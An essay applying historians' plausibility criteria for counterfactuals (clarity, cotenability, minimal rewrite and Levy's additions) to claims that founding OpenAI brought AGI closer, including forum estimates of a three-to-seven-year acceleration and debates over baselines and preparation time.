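# Plausibility criteria for counterfactual histories of AI development

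## What a counterfactual history is and why verdicts on AI strategy need one

A counterfactual history is an account of what would have followed if some past event or decision had been different. Historians and political scientists write such accounts to work out which events mattered. People who argue about artificial intelligence use them to judge past strategy, often in a single sentence such as "without OpenAI, AGI would be years further off." OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT, founded in 2015 with the declared aim of making advanced AI safe and good for everyone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

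Quite a few people who worry about AI think that founding OpenAI was a mistake. They mostly grant that the founders meant well and that the company hired good safety researchers, but they object that it brought a dangerous technology closer. "Closer" is a comparison with a world in which the company did not exist. The post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* makes that comparison in its title. It argues that if OpenAI is working on things relevant to a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), its existence makes an arms race with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, more likely than if nobody had founded OpenAI.

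Defenders of OpenAI also rely on a counterfactual. They say models were already growing and chips were getting cheaper, so someone else, perhaps with less interest in safety, would have built much the same thing soon afterwards. If they are right, the complaint about speed fails. Two people can therefore agree on everything OpenAI did and still reach different verdicts because they disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

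Assessing the effects of nuclear weapons also requires imagining a world without them, as Lebow (2000) points out in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*. People who think the bomb did more good than harm during the cold war believe that without it the superpowers would have gone to war, or at least would have been more likely to. The political scientist John Mueller thinks memories of the Second World War would have kept the peace anyway. Other critics think the cold war would have been milder without the bomb and might have ended sooner.

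### The parts of the claim

The claim "If nobody had founded OpenAI, AGI would arrive years later" has an antecedent, which is the change made to the past, and a consequent, which is the outcome said to follow. The antecedent does not imply the consequent on its own. A connecting principle is an assumption or generalization that links the two, and this claim needs several.

One of them concerns scaling, which means making AI models larger and training them with more data and computation in the expectation that they will become more capable. In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor GPT-2. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) recalls that people at first scoffed at the GPT-3 paper as wasteful. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an earlier essay by the same writer, called the idea so unpopular that few organisations were likely to change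 their research because of it. Someone who accepts this account can argue that, without OpenAI, nobody would have made the same bet for a long time. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) supports a similar argument. In RLHF, people judge which of a model's answers they prefer and developers train the model towards those answers, which is how OpenAI turned a predictor of text into a usable assistant. A rough guess from 2023 was that ChatGPT-like systems would have arrived three to seven years later without OpenAI, on the premise that few organisations could have bet on both scaling and RLHF, and fewer would have.

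But ChatGPT is not AGI, so the claim also needs a principle about what limits progress as a whole. The same antecedent leads to AGI arrival dates that are years apart, depending on which principle is assumed. If the limit is ideas, a company that finds a key idea early brings forward everything after it, including AGI. If the limit is computing power, which grows at its own pace, OpenAI may have brought GPT-3 and GPT-4 forward while leaving the arrival of AGI about where it was.

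Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, relies on a philosophical account of counterfactuals that makes this structure plain. On that account, a counterfactual is a condensed argument. "If that match had been struck, it would have lit" holds because of laws about sulphur, oxygen, friction and heat, together with particular facts, such as that the match was dry. Written out, with A for the antecedent, C for the consequent and P₁ to Pₙ for the connecting principles and background facts, the claim is that

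A, together with P₁, …, Pₙ, implies C.

The sentence about OpenAI consists of A and C. The speaker has usually left out the Ps, which contain almost everything worth arguing about.

A backfire verdict is the judgment that an intervention meant to reduce risk from AI left that risk higher than it would have been without the intervention. "Founding OpenAI was a mistake" is usually such a verdict. Supporting it requires both a counterfactual history without OpenAI and a reason to think that history would have been safer, because AGI that arrives later is not necessarily safer. Some people who think computing power is what limits AI progress even count OpenAI's early models as a benefit, since the models gave safety researchers something to study and gave everyone else a warning.

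### Why causal claims imply counterfactuals

The claim that OpenAI caused progress to speed up relies on an imagined world, even if the writer never describes one. The sociologist Max Weber explained why in a 1905 essay, using the example of Otto von Bismarck's decision to go to war in 1866. The historian Eduard Meyer had thought it pointless to ask what would have happened if Bismarck had decided otherwise. Weber answered that the question bears on how much causal significance historians should give that decision among innumerable other factors. A historian who calls the decision important implies that a different one would have changed something.

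Fearon argues that an analyst who thinks C caused E, and cannot run an experiment, has only two strategies. The analyst can imagine that C had been absent and ask whether E would still have happened, or can look for other actual cases that resemble this one except that C is missing. A study's degrees of freedom equal the number of cases minus the number of proposed causes minus one. One case and one proposed cause give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which is too few to support a causal conclusion, so the analyst has to add cases, real or imagined. We can't observe the last decade of AI research without OpenAI, so for this claim the added case will be mostly imagined.

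Comparing real cases also depends on a counterfactual. Regression analysis estimates a cause's effect from many cases, and outside experiments it assumes that the causes omitted from the analysis are unrelated to those included. Fearon shows that this assumption is credible only if the omitted causes would not have differed systematically had the included causes taken different values. For example, if the branches of AI that OpenAI entered advanced faster than those it ignored, that is evidence of OpenAI's influence only on the assumption that they would not have advanced faster anyway. OpenAI may well have picked them because they were about to advance.

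The two strategies draw support from different sources. Comparing many cases yields a frequency and some measure of how likely the result is to be due to chance. An imagined case yields neither, so its support comes from general principles that have some independent support and from historical facts about the situation. Sometimes these are enough. Fearon remarks that nobody needs a survey to show that a gunshot through the heart caused a death. The principles behind the OpenAI claim are much less secure.

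Claims about relative importance are even harder to support. To argue that A mattered more than B, an analyst needs at least two imagined cases, one with A but not B, and one with B but not A. For example, someone who claims that OpenAI mattered more than cheap computing has to describe a world with cheap chips but no OpenAI and a world with OpenAI but expensive chips, then show that progress would have been faster in the second. Few people who make such comparisons about AI do this.

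If A caused B, then B would probably have been different without A, but many things that pass this test are not what we would call causes. Fearon's example is Pascal's remark about Cleopatra's nose. If it had been shorter, Antony might not have fallen for her, and Western history might have gone another way, yet nobody wants to call the nose a cause of the First World War. One solution is to reserve "cause" for things that regularly produce the effect. Another is to require that the event made this particular outcome more likely than the many others that could have followed. The second suits arguments about strategy better. If the parents of one OpenAI founder had never met, the company might not exist, but their meeting did not make a race to AGI more likely than countless other futures.

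Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, agrees that nearly all causal statements imply a counterfactual, but notes that statements of sufficient conditions do not imply a specific one. A statement that x is necessary for y is itself a counterfactual, because it means that y would not happen without x. A statement that x is sufficient for y does not specify what would happen without x, because some other factor z might also be enough to produce y. It does imply that if y had not happened, then x had not happened, but this counterfactual changes the outcome rather than the cause. Levy adds that removing x closes one path to y, which presumably makes y somewhat less likely.

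This exception matters a good deal for AI. The record shows that a well-funded laboratory willing to bet on scaling was enough to produce GPT-3. That is a claim of sufficiency, and it leaves open whether Google or anyone else was also on the way there. "Without OpenAI, AGI would be years further off" is a claim that OpenAI was necessary for AGI to arrive by a certain date. People easily move from the first claim to the second because the evidence for the first is so good.

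### The objection that such histories are worthless

Many historians have rejected counterfactual history. E. H. Carr compared counterfactuals to parlour games. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott, writing in 1933, called counterfactual history "a monstrous incursion of science into the world of history". Richard Evans, in a 2013 book on the subject, found wishful thinking everywhere in it. Levy sorts the complaints into three. The first is that the choice of turning point is arbitrary, since any history contains endless moments at which an author could begin. The second is that the consequences of the turning point are speculative, since nobody can observe them. The third is that the result is self-serving, because authors build what Levy calls "counterfactuals of convenience" to support what they already believed. This practice dates back to antiquity. The Roman historian Livy argued that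 Alexander the Great would have lost if he had invaded Rome, and some scholars read the passage as a veiled attack on the idea that great men make history, and possibly on the emperor Augustus.

A counterfactual history of AI also has to justify its starting point, whether that is the founding of OpenAI, the founding of DeepMind, or the decision to train GPT-3. A critic of OpenAI can pick a world in which nobody else bets on scaling, and a supporter can pick one in which a careless rival wins, without either misstating a fact. Lebow gives an example of how far the choice of alternative can settle a verdict. The Allied victory in the First World War is usually considered good because it kept an expansionist power from dominating the European continent, but it was a disaster for the Jews of Poland, since a German victory would almost certainly have meant no Hitler and no Holocaust. Lebow leaves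 open how often people reason from the alternative history to the verdict and how often they start from the verdict, though survey evidence suggests that experts' theories influence which alternatives they will consider.

The standard reply is that historians who refuse to write counterfactuals still use them implicitly. Carr, the best example, maintained in his history of the Soviet Union that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin. Lebow says such counterfactuals are "smuggled into" factual narratives.

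Counterfactuals smuggled into an argument can do real damage. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, former Kennedy administration officials and many scholars held that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would never have sent the missiles if Kennedy had been firmer in earlier confrontations. There was no evidence for this, but according to Lebow it became conventional wisdom and helped to shape later policy, including the intervention in Vietnam. Evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev years indicated instead that Khrushchev had sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the American navy would stop any ships that carried them openly.

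An explicit counterfactual at least gives critics specific claims to dispute. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued that Europe's leaders went to war in 1914 partly because they overrated the advantages of attacking first, and he spelled out how the crisis would have gone without that mistake. Scott Sagan could then object to a specific step. He argued that armies built purely for defence might have left states unable to protect their allies and led to wars of another kind.

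The reply shows that counterfactuals are hard to avoid, but not that anyone is good at them, so the three complaints still stand. Lebow goes further and argues that factual and counterfactual history differ only in degree, since ordinary historians also infer motives and causes that no document records. He is partly right. Historians have used German archives to ask at what point Britain and France could no longer have deterred Hitler, and Google's internal papers from 2019 might similarly show how close it was to building its own GPT-3. But such papers record only a company's plans, not what it would have done with them in a world without a competitor, and Levy is right that claims about the real world are easier to test, at least in principle.

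Historians have made little use of the tests available to them. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) observes that scholars of the past routinely rely on their expert judgment and that few have considered making explicit predictions and checking them. People arguing about AI strategy rarely make and check such predictions either, and they have fewer archives to draw on.

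### The criteria

If counterfactuals are both unavoidable and easy to abuse, it makes sense to have rules for them. Tetlock and Belkin, in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996, reissued 2020), noticed that scholars of international relations had no such rules and proposed six criteria for telling plausible counterfactuals from implausible ones. Later writers mostly adopted these criteria with adjustments. Levy's 2015 revision, for example, merges some of the six and adds four.

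| Criterion | Requirement | Levy's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | State exactly what changes in the past and what outcome follows. | Keeps it, and asks for the causal path as well |
| Cotenability | Use connecting principles that are consistent with each other and with the antecedent. | Keeps it |
| Minimal rewrite | Choose an antecedent that alters as few well-established historical facts as possible. | Keeps it |
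| Theoretical consistency | Use connecting principles that agree with well-established theories. | Keeps it, and widens it to cover the next two |
| Statistical consistency | Use connecting principles that agree with well-established statistical generalizations. | Folds it into theoretical consistency |
| Projectability | Draw testable implications from the connecting principles and check them against other real cases. | Folds it into theoretical consistency |
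| Historical accuracy | Keep the whole path to the consequent in line with the known facts at the point of divergence. | Adds it |
| Temporal proximity | Prefer consequents that follow soon, through few steps. | Adds it |
| Redirecting counterfactuals | Look for later events that would bring history back towards its actual course. | Adds it |
| Comparison of rivals | Test the counterfactual against competing ones. | Adds it |

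The merger is less drastic than it looks. Levy argues that a theory which fits no statistics and predicts nothing in new cases was never well established, so the two tests are part of what "well established" means. He also loosens the statistical test. International relations has few solid statistical laws, and Levy asks what statistics could settle whether Al Gore, as president, would have invaded Iraq in 2003. Other evidence, such as case studies and records of leaders' intentions, has to count too. Research on AI has better statistics than diplomacy for some links in a causal chain, but hardly any for others, such as what a rival company's managers would have decided.

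Some of the four additions were not new in 2015. Fearon had proposed the proximity test in Tetlock and Belkin's own volume, and Lebow had written about events that return history to its course. Historical accuracy extends a requirement that Tetlock and Belkin had applied mainly to the antecedent. Under Levy's version, even if the founding of OpenAI was a close call, the account of what would have followed must also fit who the researchers were in 2015, what they believed and who else would have hired them.

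The criteria do not favour dramatic answers, although critics such as Carr suspected that counterfactuals exist to make history look like a string of accidents. A careful counterfactual can just as well conclude that little would have changed. Frank Harvey's study of a Gore presidency, which Levy holds up as a model of method, found that Gore would probably have gone to war in Iraq too. The corresponding finding for AI would be that AGI comes at about the same time without OpenAI.

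In 2000, Lebow reviewed the existing criteria, found many of them unrealistic and too restrictive, and proposed eight of his own for antecedents that could realistically have come about. He thought the method should fit the purpose. Someone exploring the logic of a theory can imagine worlds that could never have arisen, but someone explaining a particular event cannot. The claim about OpenAI is an explanation of a particular event, so it is fair to apply the stricter rules.

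A harder problem is that rival theories support different counterfactuals. Tetlock and Belkin were disturbed to find that each school of thought in their field could produce its own set of supporting counterfactuals, all respectable by its own standards. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, a commentary on the six criteria, is untroubled by this and recommends mapping the possible histories that each theory allows instead of trying to eliminate all but one. That is reasonable advice for planning, but someone who wants to know whether founding OpenAI was a mistake has to choose between histories. If ideas limit progress, the company lost the world years, but if computing power does, it lost the world almost no time. Levy's last criterion is meant for this situation. It requires the person making the claim to compare the two histories and say which has the better evidence,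 and why.

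## Stating exactly what is changed and what outcome is compared

The claim that the First World War would not have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo in June 1914 is inexact because, as Levy shows, he could have survived in several ways. The assassin, Gavrilo Princip, could have missed both the archduke and his wife Sophie, who in reality died too, or he could have killed only her. He could have held his fire after the first bomb of the day went off. Or nobody could have tried to kill the archduke at all. Austria-Hungary's response, and therefore the likelihood of war, would depend on which of these happened. The government in Vienna would have had no new grievance if there had been no attempt, but it might still have moved against Serbia if the wife of the heir to the throne had been murdered.

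The outcome "no war" is just as vague. It could mean no local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia or no world war, either in the summer of 1914 or over the next several years. Combining the four antecedents with these four outcomes gives sixteen claims, and a historian could reasonably accept some and reject others.

Under Levy's clarity criterion, an analyst should state the exact antecedent and consequent, the causal path between them, and whether the antecedent would make the consequent certain or only more likely. If several paths lead to the same outcome, or one change could lead to several outcomes, they should list them.

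### The guess of three to seven years

The 2023 guess that OpenAI brought ChatGPT-like systems forward by three to seven years comes from the comments on Andrew Critch's LessWrong post *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*. Critch, who has long worked on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), judged OpenAI a good influence overall, mainly because its helpful but fallible products had let the public discuss AI in concrete terms.

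A commenter replied that OpenAI had probably done more harm than good. The commenter credited the company for its charter, its unusual legal structure, its decision to keep the technical details of GPT-4 secret, and its promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. But the commenter thought none of this made up for "burning 3 to 7 years of the timeline".

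The commenter's counterfactual keeps OpenAI in history but assumes it did not decide to scale GPT-2 up into GPT-3 or to invest in RLHF. The outcome compared is the date at which someone would have developed ChatGPT-like capabilities. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so the guess puts the first comparable system between late 2025 and late 2029. The commenter described the number as eyeballed and not very confident, asked for better-informed estimates, and attached no probability to the range.

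The commenter chose ChatGPT because its release was when the world started paying attention to AI. The commenter thought that building something as impressive as GPT-4 would then take at most three more years. Since three years is only an upper limit and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the delay to a GPT-4-like system could be anything from a little under three years to almost ten. The range of possible delays has widened from four years to about seven, even though GPT-4 is only one model later.

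The "timeline" in the verdict is the timeline to AGI, a much later event than ChatGPT's release. To conclude that a delay to ChatGPT would delay AGI equally, the commenter also assumed that new ideas limit progress more than computing power does.

Another commenter accepted the number for the sake of argument but questioned whether it measured the right thing. Before language models, people who worked on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) often assumed that an AGI would work more like a computer program than like a human mind, and language models undermined this and some other assumptions. On this view, most alignment research done before language models would have been a dead end, so extra years without them would have been worth very little. The first commenter restated the point by saying that the years that count are those between when researchers can make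 real technical progress and when AGI arrives, and called this period "preparation time". The other commenter fully agreed with this restatement.

If OpenAI's decisions brought capable language models forward by *l* years and AGI forward by *a* years, preparation time grew by *l* − *a* years. Suppose *l* is five. Preparation time then stays the same if AGI also comes five years sooner, grows by five years if the date of AGI does not move, and shrinks by three years if AGI comes eight years sooner. The guess of three to seven years is only about *l*, so it is consistent with all three cases.

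The first commenter guessed that language models arrive a fairly predictable time before AGI, because they are useful enough to drive its development. If so, *a* and *l* are roughly equal, and OpenAI used up almost no preparation time. People may still have lost years of life, though. The commenter had listed three to seven more years of life for everyone as a separate benefit of delay, and the reply about preparation time does not address that benefit.

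*Steelmanning OpenAI's Short Timelines Slow Takeoff Goal*, another forum post, sets out a similar case, that it makes little difference whether AGI arrives in five years or fifteen because only the last few years matter. It also gives a reason why a late start could shorten those years. If researchers had not invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, until 2032, far better hardware would already have been available, and in the post's scenario they reach a "GPT-8" by 2035.

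The reply about preparation time is right that a year of delay does not automatically add a year of useful work, but it undervalues the earlier research. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were using RLHF to train simulated robots in 2017, before the first GPT model existed, and the method was later applied to language models. It seems fairer to count the early years at less than full value. If a year of research before language models is worth a fifth of a year after them, moving both dates five years earlier loses the equivalent of one year of the later research.

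### Four ways to remove OpenAI

"Without OpenAI" can mean at least four different changes to the past.

| Antecedent | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody founds OpenAI | The company, its research, its products and its promises | The people who would have worked there |
| OpenAI exists but stays small | The money for very large models | A modest laboratory with a safety team and a public voice |
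| OpenAI never produces GPT-3 | The demonstration that a much larger model can do much more | The company, GPT-2 and its other research |
| OpenAI does not release ChatGPT in November 2022 | The public sensation of that winter | GPT-3 and the models behind ChatGPT |

Only the first of these can support the verdict that founding OpenAI was a mistake. It is also the hardest to think through, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015, and an analyst who removes it has to imagine seven years of different history before reaching ChatGPT's release. People who wish OpenAI had remained a modest nonprofit object to its growth, and they can consistently think that founding it was a good idea.

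"No GPT-3" is ambiguous, because OpenAI could have declined to train the model or trained it without publishing the results. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, gave a reason to care about the difference (quoted in Willison 2024). He recalled that around 2011, progress seemed limited mainly by algorithms, and it was unclear how much a computer ten times bigger would help. The GPT-3 paper showed that simply training a bigger model would improve performance on a wide range of practical tasks. For readers like Karpathy, publication mattered as well as training. But there may have been few such readers in May 2020, when the paper came out and met with the scorn that *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* describes.

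"No public ChatGPT" could mean no release, a later release, or the same model released in a form that few people would have tried. The release seemed less important inside OpenAI at the time than it did later. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), many employees did not notice it. Others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. *Inside ChatGPT, keeping the lights on while bailing out the hold* (2026) quotes Lenny Bogdonoff, a former employee who worked on the earlier system that the chat format came from. Bogdonoff writes that most of the staff did not see the format's significance compared with alternatives such as an interface for completing code.

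Another commenter on Critch's post guessed that Google and others were only about six months away from releases of their own. This does not conflict with the estimate of three to seven years for OpenAI's influence, because the commenter was imagining only that OpenAI's releases were missing. In that scenario, OpenAI had still bet on scaling and everyone had seen the results. Without that bet, Google would have had less reason to be so close to a release.

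The effect to look for also depends on the antecedent. In *The ChatGPT Moment*, kmoptimal imagines a history without ChatGPT and concedes that its release may have sped up the race to AGI. But the essay mainly argues that ChatGPT let ordinary people see what AI could do before Google, business software companies and the national security state had it under their control. That argument concerns the 2022 decision to release ChatGPT, and it would do little to defend the 2015 decision to found OpenAI.

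### Four outcomes, and which of them anyone can observe

The outcome should at least be measurable in the real world, because analysts can't observe it in a world that did not happen and can only estimate how it would have differed.

A product's release date is the easiest outcome to measure, but a poor guide to progress, because companies hold back finished models. The commenter who guessed three to seven years noted that Google's PaLM was probably the most powerful language model in the world at one point, and Google did not release it as a product. A forecast about a release also needs to define the product. The same commenter gave Google a 50% chance of releasing a ChatGPT competitor before 2024 and a 90% chance before 2025, but Google had opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, so "competitor" presumably meant something better than Bard.

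Using a capability level as the outcome avoids some of these problems. "The first model to match GPT-4 on these particular tests" can be dated in the real world, whether or not the model was on sale, provided that its developer eventually publishes the scores. A capability level is probably the best outcome for claims about speed.

The arrival of AGI is a much less suitable outcome to compare. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, objects to the term because experts use it in such different ways. She prefers "human-level AI", which sounds vaguer and so prompts people to ask what it is human-level at. Two people who agree that OpenAI brought AGI forward by four years may have different events in mind, and there is no agreed date of AGI's actual arrival from which to measure the four years.

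Risk is a probability that people can estimate but not observe, even after the fact. If AGI arrives and humanity survives, the risk may have been 1% or 60%. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* puts humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty years at around 20%, but gives no figure for a world without OpenAI. The post's judgment that OpenAI has reduced the risk depends on the difference between those two probabilities, as would a judgment that OpenAI has backfired by increasing it.

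People also mix other outcomes in with these. In a forum thread from the summer of 2020, one participant thought that OpenAI's belief in scaling put it "at best a handful of years" ahead of companies that were enlarging their models for ordinary commercial reasons. Another answered that a handful of years decides who reaches AGI first. Both could be right, since when AGI arrives and who builds it are different outcomes. In a separate argument about how much investment ChatGPT had attracted, someone proposed asking how much investment it had brought forward, and by how long. That is a better question, because much of the money would have come anyway.

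### Compared with what

The 2020 thread began with the question of whether OpenAI was increasing existential risk. One reply pointed out that "increasing" requires a baseline, a specific alternative history to compare with the actual one, and that the choice was not obvious. The writer gave the example of their former employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small AI safety nonprofit. In the alternative history, its staff could vanish, it could collapse and its staff find other jobs, another organisation could absorb it, or it could carry on with the same people and no mission. The writer added that the effect of slightly more or less money was a separate question, and that firing any current employee might do harm even if hiring anyone else would do no good.

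The questioner then settled on a world in which OpenAI does not exist but its researchers do. Under this baseline, OpenAI gets credit or blame only for what it added by bringing those people together, such as money, a shared direction and a culture. The questioner saw that this world would look better than the real one if pushing scaling is dangerous and the safety researchers would have found funding elsewhere. It would look worse if somebody less careful would have pushed scaling anyway, or if OpenAI gave its safety team something that other employers would not have.

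If the baseline is a world without OpenAI in which nobody else does its work, everything OpenAI did counts as its effect. Anyone who counts all of the company's achievements as its effect on the world is using this baseline, though few people would defend it if asked.

The third option puts a typical rival in OpenAI's place. If the rival appears at the same time and moves at the same speed, the complaint about speed no longer applies and the comparison is only about conduct. The commenter who guessed three to seven years thought OpenAI's conduct was better than that of a random draw from the AI companies that might have existed, perhaps at the 90th percentile.

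That commenter's verdict used two baselines. The one for speed assumes that nobody makes OpenAI's bets for years, and the one for conduct assumes that an ordinary company takes OpenAI's place. Combining them gives a comparison between an unusually responsible company now and an average one three to seven years later. This is a trade-off, and people who agree on the length of the delay and the difference in conduct could still disagree about which outcome to prefer.

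The choice of baseline also explains most of the disagreement with Critch about OpenAI's products. Critch counted their release as OpenAI's main contribution to safety. The commenter gave no credit for it, because nearly any company with an impressive new technology would have sold it. A release's good effects do not count in OpenAI's favour if a rival's release would have had the same effects. Critch also praises OpenAI's testimony to Congress, comparing the company both with a less open OpenAI and with no OpenAI at all. These are separate claims, because with no OpenAI, someone else might have testified.

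### The price of detail

After all this it is tempting to specify everything, but each added detail gives the story another chance to be wrong. Take a fairly careful argument that the world would have been safer without OpenAI:

1. No other laboratory trains a language model of GPT-3's size for at least three years.
2. Investors meanwhile keep most of their money out of large models.
3. No other route to AGI speeds up instead.
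4. Cheaper chips do not let the latecomers make up the lost time.
5. The people who eventually build AGI are at least as careful as those building it now.

Suppose each of the five steps has an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the argument is more likely to fail than to succeed even though each step is likely. At 90% per step, the chance is 59%. To be 80% sure of the conclusion from this argument, one would need to be almost 96% sure of each step, and few people are that sure of any claim about the rival laboratories of 2020.

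The 33% is the probability of this one path, and other paths may lead to the same outcome. If investors had invested heavily in large models and regulators had then stopped the spending, step 2 would fail and the world might still be safer. The probability of the outcome is the sum over all such paths, so it is at least 33% and could be much higher. The remaining 67% covers every history in which at least one step fails, including some in which the world is safer anyway. Each 80% must also be conditional on the earlier steps. The fact that few people believed in scaling supports both step 1 and step 2, so someone who judges the steps separately and then multiplies will probably get too low a number.

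*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* tells a detailed story with a huge antecedent. There is no AI safety movement, nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Language models spread quietly through back offices in a "productivity spring" of 2025. During the pandemic, supply problems and European regulators push ASML, the Dutch firm with a monopoly on the most advanced chip-making machines, into licensing its technology to other companies, so chips later become plentiful. By the start of 2027, firms are putting billions of dollars into models. AGI comes later than in our world, but the final acceleration is faster and hardly anyone is watching for danger.

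The author writes that "none of this is evidence" and offers the story as a caution against an equally fictitious one, in which removing the safety-minded companies simply gives everyone more time. The story serves that purpose, because one coherent alternative is enough to show that more time does not follow automatically. It is very improbable as an estimate of what would have happened. The licensing deal alone is unlikely, and it has no strong connection to the absence of a safety movement. Removing the deal from the story would lose little and leave a shorter argument that firms would have discovered scaling later, on cheaper hardware and with less thought for safety, and would then have moved faster. This shorter argument is more likely to be true and easier to dispute.

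Levy recommends a moderate degree of specificity for both the antecedent and the consequent of a counterfactual. Detail in the antecedent makes it less likely that history could have taken that turn, and detail in the consequent makes it less likely that the turn would have led there. But extra detail in the antecedent has a benefit that extra detail in the consequent lacks, because it can make the consequent easier to judge. For example, saying that Princip fired and missed, instead of just that the archduke survived, describes a less probable event but makes it much easier to judge how Austria-Hungary would have responded.

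A moderately specific claim about OpenAI might be that if its leaders had decided in 2019 not to train anything much larger than GPT-2, probably no other laboratory would have published a model as capable as GPT-3 before 2023. This specifies a decision, a capability and a date. It leaves open which laboratory would have published such a model first and why, because a wrong guess about either would make the claim false without changing how important OpenAI was.

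## Changing as little of the record as possible

An antecedent can be precise and still describe something that could never have happened. The minimal-rewrite rule guards against this by requiring that an antecedent change as few well-established facts as possible.

A researcher testing a drug gives it to one of two groups that are otherwise as alike as possible, so that the drug is the most likely explanation of any difference between them. Likewise, a historian who changes one thing about 1914 and leaves the rest alone can attribute a different outcome to that change. After five changes, nobody can tell which mattered. Levy admits that no historian can change only one thing, because societies are so interconnected that any change causes more. Still, some antecedents come much closer to a single change than others.

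The survival of Archduke Franz Ferdinand comes about as close as any counterfactual to a minimal rewrite of history. In Lebow's telling, one of Princip's accomplices attacked the archduke's car on the way to city hall and missed. Princip was lamenting the failure when the procession took a wrong turn and the car stopped in front of him so that the vehicles ahead could back up. Without the wrong turn, the archduke would probably have gone home alive. Levy thinks the plot was more likely to fail than to succeed, and he concludes from such cases that a rewrite is better when the alternative was more probable beforehand and the actual event less probable.

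The rule limits only the antecedent. The outcome may differ from real history by any amount, since the size of that difference is what the historian is trying to find out. P(A) is the probability, judged beforehand, that the antecedent happens, and P(C | A) is the probability that the consequent follows if it does. A few disputed ballots in Florida would have made Al Gore president in 2000, so P(A) was close to a half. It is much harder to estimate P(C | A), the probability that President Gore would have kept out of Iraq. Similarly, it is easy to imagine OpenAI running out of money in 2017, but that doesn't help us estimate when GPT-3 would then have arrived.

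The claim that there would have been no cold war if the Soviet Union had been a democracy in 1945 changes more of the record than it seems to. Political systems take shape slowly, and whatever might have made the Soviet Union democratic by 1945 would have changed a great deal else. Levy objects that nobody could then trace the absence of a cold war to democracy.

The number of changes is therefore a rough guide at best. Lebow thinks their nature matters more, and that several small, realistic changes can be more plausible than a single unrealistic one. To ask how the cold war would have ended without Ronald Reagan, he would sooner move John Hinckley's bullet a few millimetres in 1981 than invent a series of events in which Reagan loses the 1980 election. He also wants a mechanism for the change. He objects to altering Cleopatra's nose because the change is arbitrary, not because it is small.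 Nothing in the situation gave her any reason to be less attractive.

### Which alternatives were really open

Requiring only that history "could realistically have gone differently" leaves a lot to the writer's imagination, so some scholars have proposed stricter tests. The historian Niall Ferguson accepts only alternatives that people at the time considered and recorded in a form that survives. In Elman, Ferguson and Mueller's *Forum on "Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis"* (2017), he defends this test by arguing that there is no other way to know what people were contemplating.

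Lebow objects that the test excludes accidents, such as the driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo, which nobody had considered in writing beforehand. It would also exclude illness, bad weather, blunders and impulsive acts, although many of the best minimal rewrites depend on them. Lebow adds that Ferguson broke his own rule when he argued that a stronger Germany might have averted the First World War. That argument relied on General Ludendorff's 1913 plan to add 300,000 men to the army. The German chancellor never seriously considered the plan, and Ferguson himself had described the extra spending as politically impossible.

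Levy also finds the test too strict, because people do not write everything down and some records are lost. Colin Elman, who introduced the forum, suspects that the two men disagree less than they think, since Ferguson allows other forms of record and Levy would add interviews with people who were there. Ferguson's test seems reasonable for deliberate decisions but wrong for accidents. It is also weaker for AI companies, because their internal emails often become public through lawsuits, in which each party publishes the emails that help its case. The surviving record of what people considered is therefore far from a fair sample.

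A narrower test would allow only options that were available and that the relevant people considered but narrowly defeated. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, give this test as an example of how the minimal-rewrite rule can restrain speculation. A critical juncture is a fairly short period in which people's choices are much likelier than usual to affect the outcome. They insist that such a period can end with the previous situation restored, so historians who study only the junctures that led to change have a biased sample. Histories of AI have the same bias when they list foundings and product launches but leave out occasions when something nearly happened.

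In his chapter of Goertz and Levy's *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (2005), Paul Schroeder, a historian of European diplomacy, wants historians to examine the alternatives people failed to see or take seriously, as well as those they considered. Levy agrees, provided the historian explains why people missed the option. If a message went astray in an office that normally worked well, or an erratic leader ignored the option for no clear reason, restoring the option is a minimal rewrite. If the leaders passed it over because they thought its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits, restoring it is not minimal, because the historian would also have to change their reasons.

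Levy's condition helps assess the claim that Google could have built GPT-3 first. Google's researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and the company had more than enough computers. A world in which Google went first differs little from ours if a proposal for a very large language model got lost in the organisation. If managers instead looked at the cost and saw no return, we would also have to imagine different managers or cheaper chips.

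### From small rewrites to large ones

Antecedents in arguments about AI differ widely in how much of the record they change. The table ranks some of them from the smallest change to the largest.

| Antecedent | What has to change |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT comes out six months later | The timing of one product decision |
| OpenAI runs out of money before it can train GPT-3 | The decisions of a few donors and investors |
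| Elon Musk takes control of OpenAI in 2017 | The answer of the other founders |
| OpenAI's leaders choose to stop at GPT-2 | A strategy they had held since at least 2017 |
| Nobody founds OpenAI | The motives of several determined people, or their ability to work together |
| Nobody founds DeepMind | DeepMind's own origins, and much of the reason for founding OpenAI |
| Nobody takes AGI seriously | The beliefs of many people in several countries over decades |
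| Chips stop getting cheaper in 2012 | The economics of a worldwide industry |

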